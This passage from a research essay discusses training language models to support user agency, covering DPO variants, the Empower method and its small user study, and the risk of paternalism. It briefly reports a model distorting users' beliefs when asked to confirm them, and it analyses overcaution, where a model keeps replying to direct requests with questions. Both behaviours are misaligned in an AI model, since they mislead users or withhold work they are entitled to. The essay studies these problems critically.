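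An apparent conflict between approval and agency could be a side effect of how the model generates text or how the scorer treats length, so measuring it requires care. In an experiment on data that GPT-4 had labelled, helpfulness and truthfulness seemed compatible before training, but every trained policy scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model. Many answers were very long and repetitive, and both scores rose when the researchers generated them again with controls on repetition.

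Training one policy per setting is also impractical if every user wants a different setting. Tsoi and Dönmez tried averaging the weights of the two nearest policies. The averaged policy was closer overall to a directly trained policy than the single nearest policy was, but it still differed greatly at some settings. Each result comes from one training run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

A single model can instead take the user's weights from its prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this by training on many different weightings, with rewards combined in the stated proportions. *MATO* (2026) reports that stating weights in the prompt gave uneven control over helpfulness and humour when the model had not been trained to use them. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes a method closer to DPO, which mixes preferences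 about several qualities according to randomly drawn weights. Its loss is linear in those weights, so if the model is not given them during training, they average out and the result is the same as training on an equal mixture.

A user setting supports agency mainly because the user chooses it in advance. A student who chooses "hints only" at the start of term is making a more considered judgement than one who gives a thumbs-up to a finished essay at midnight. This advantage disappears if the product infers the setting from clicks and ratings, which reflect immediate approval. Many people will also keep the default, so the developer still has to choose it.

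### Training without preferences

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces Empower, a method that uses no approval labels. It trains an assistant to finish the predictable part of a person's work and then stop, so that the person makes the next real choice. The paper defines empowerment as the mutual information between a person's next action and what happens later, which is high when different choices lead to different outcomes. If everyone would write the same next line of code, writing it has almost no empowerment, so the assistant may as well do it.

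The method needs only text that people have written. It picks a random point in a document and uses a language model to compute the probability of each token that follows. It keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the user.

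In simulated coding, Gemma 3 27B played the programmer and could accept or reject each suggestion. It solved 192% more problems on average with Empower than with a supervised baseline. Gemma had also written the programs used for training, so Empower learned to predict the same model that later judged its suggestions. The supervised baselines had the same advantage, and a Llama model playing the programmer also solved more problems with Empower than with them. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure and keeps the results from real users.

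Those results come from 18 people, who each worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but chance could easily explain that result (p = 0.24).

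Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the baseline's. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they accepted from Empower. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so the study can't separate the benefit of stopping at the right place from the benefit of interrupting less. The main result is also an immediate preference, which can miss effects on agency. The study didn't test whether people understood their code better or could write more of it alone.

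Predictability is an imperfect guide to what a person should do themselves. The name of a variable is hard to predict but rarely matters. Ellis and colleagues use unpredictability only as an upper limit on empowerment, so a hard-to-predict choice may still have little influence on the outcome. For learners, the more serious error is to assume that predictable work doesn't matter. A beginner's practice exercises may be entirely predictable to a language model, but an assistant that completes them takes away the practice. The tutor that asks for 50 divided by 2 supports agency better, even though any model could predict the answer.

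### Which stability results carry over

Much of the theory of DPO applies to the shifted loss if the agency score is fixed. For a log-linear policy, the shift adds a constant to each margin, so training is still a convex problem. The proof that gradient descent converges at a linear rate should still hold, with different constants, if the scores are bounded. Training also still needs good coverage and still risks likelihood displacement.

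Repeated rounds are risky here too, because if each new model becomes the reference for the next round, the effect of the agency score compounds along with that of approval. With w at 0.5, beta at 1 and unlimited labels, the question's probability in the worked example rises from 52% after one round to 73% after ten. Users who wanted a direct answer would get one less often with each round, even though their preferences and the chosen weight had not changed.

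Labels based on future turns are harder to fit into the theory. Both experiments always labelled the higher-scoring reply as preferred, so their labels are one-sided. The value of a clarifying question also depends on how well the model uses the user's answer. When Zhang and colleagues merged the asking and answering models into one, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points. If the model's asking and answering abilities both change during training, the labels can go out of date, whereas the proofs assume a fixed reward.

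This problem is harder when effects are delayed. Whether someone keeps a skill may depend on hundreds of conversations, so no fixed reward for a single prompt and answer can capture it. A developer could label whole conversation histories months later, but would then have to work out which answers contributed to the result, and DPO's derivation provides no method for doing so.

Disagreement among users also violates the assumption of one shared reward. Suppose half of users prefer the question by a reward gap of 2 and half prefer the directive answer by the same amount. The pooled labels are evenly split, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged and serves neither group. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) prove that DPO can learn to rank new examples correctly after a limited number of training steps, under conditions that depend on how many distinct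 kinds of preference the data contain. They leave conflicting preferences as an open problem. If the model changes what users want, as in the theory of co-evolving preferences, a policy could also converge on a preference that it helped to create.

### Paternalism and users who want a direct answer

Trying to support users' agency can easily turn into overruling them. An experienced programmer who asks for a command doesn't need a lesson, and someone with ten minutes before a deadline may have good reasons to hand over a task. People also exercise agency when they decide what to delegate. A model that answers every such request with a question puts the developer's idea of a good life ahead of the user's.

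The shifted loss doesn't require this, because the agency score can depend on what the user has asked for. Suppose the person thinking of moving adds that they have weighed everything and want a recommendation. The score could then favour the directive answer by 1, and the target margin in its favour would be 0.4 + w instead of 0.4 − w. A scorer that reads only the answer and rewards any question could not make this adjustment. Zhang and colleagues' rule that ties go to the direct answer also helps, since a question has to lead to a better result to justify the extra turn. Ellis and colleagues similarly object that clarifying questions interrupt people's work.

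But following every request would bring back the original problem, because in the usage data, people whose beliefs Claude distorted had often asked it to confirm those beliefs. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes personalisation within fixed safety limits and acknowledges that without them it could lock in people's values or help to manipulate them. Naseem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment should go beyond Harmlessness–Helpfulness and incorporate Human Agency*, want participatory methods to protect autonomy. Such methods would give users a say in where the limits lie.

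It is reasonable to let users decide how much work to hand over, while keeping fixed limits on deception and manipulation. The limits are fixed because people can't knowingly choose to believe something false, the way they can choose to have an essay written for them. Many conflicts also disappear if the model gives the direct answer together with the most important consideration against it, because users get what they asked for and can still change their minds. Developers can check whether they have gone too far by counting how often users repeat a request after the model replies with a question, and by asking those users some weeks later which kind of reply they would have wanted.
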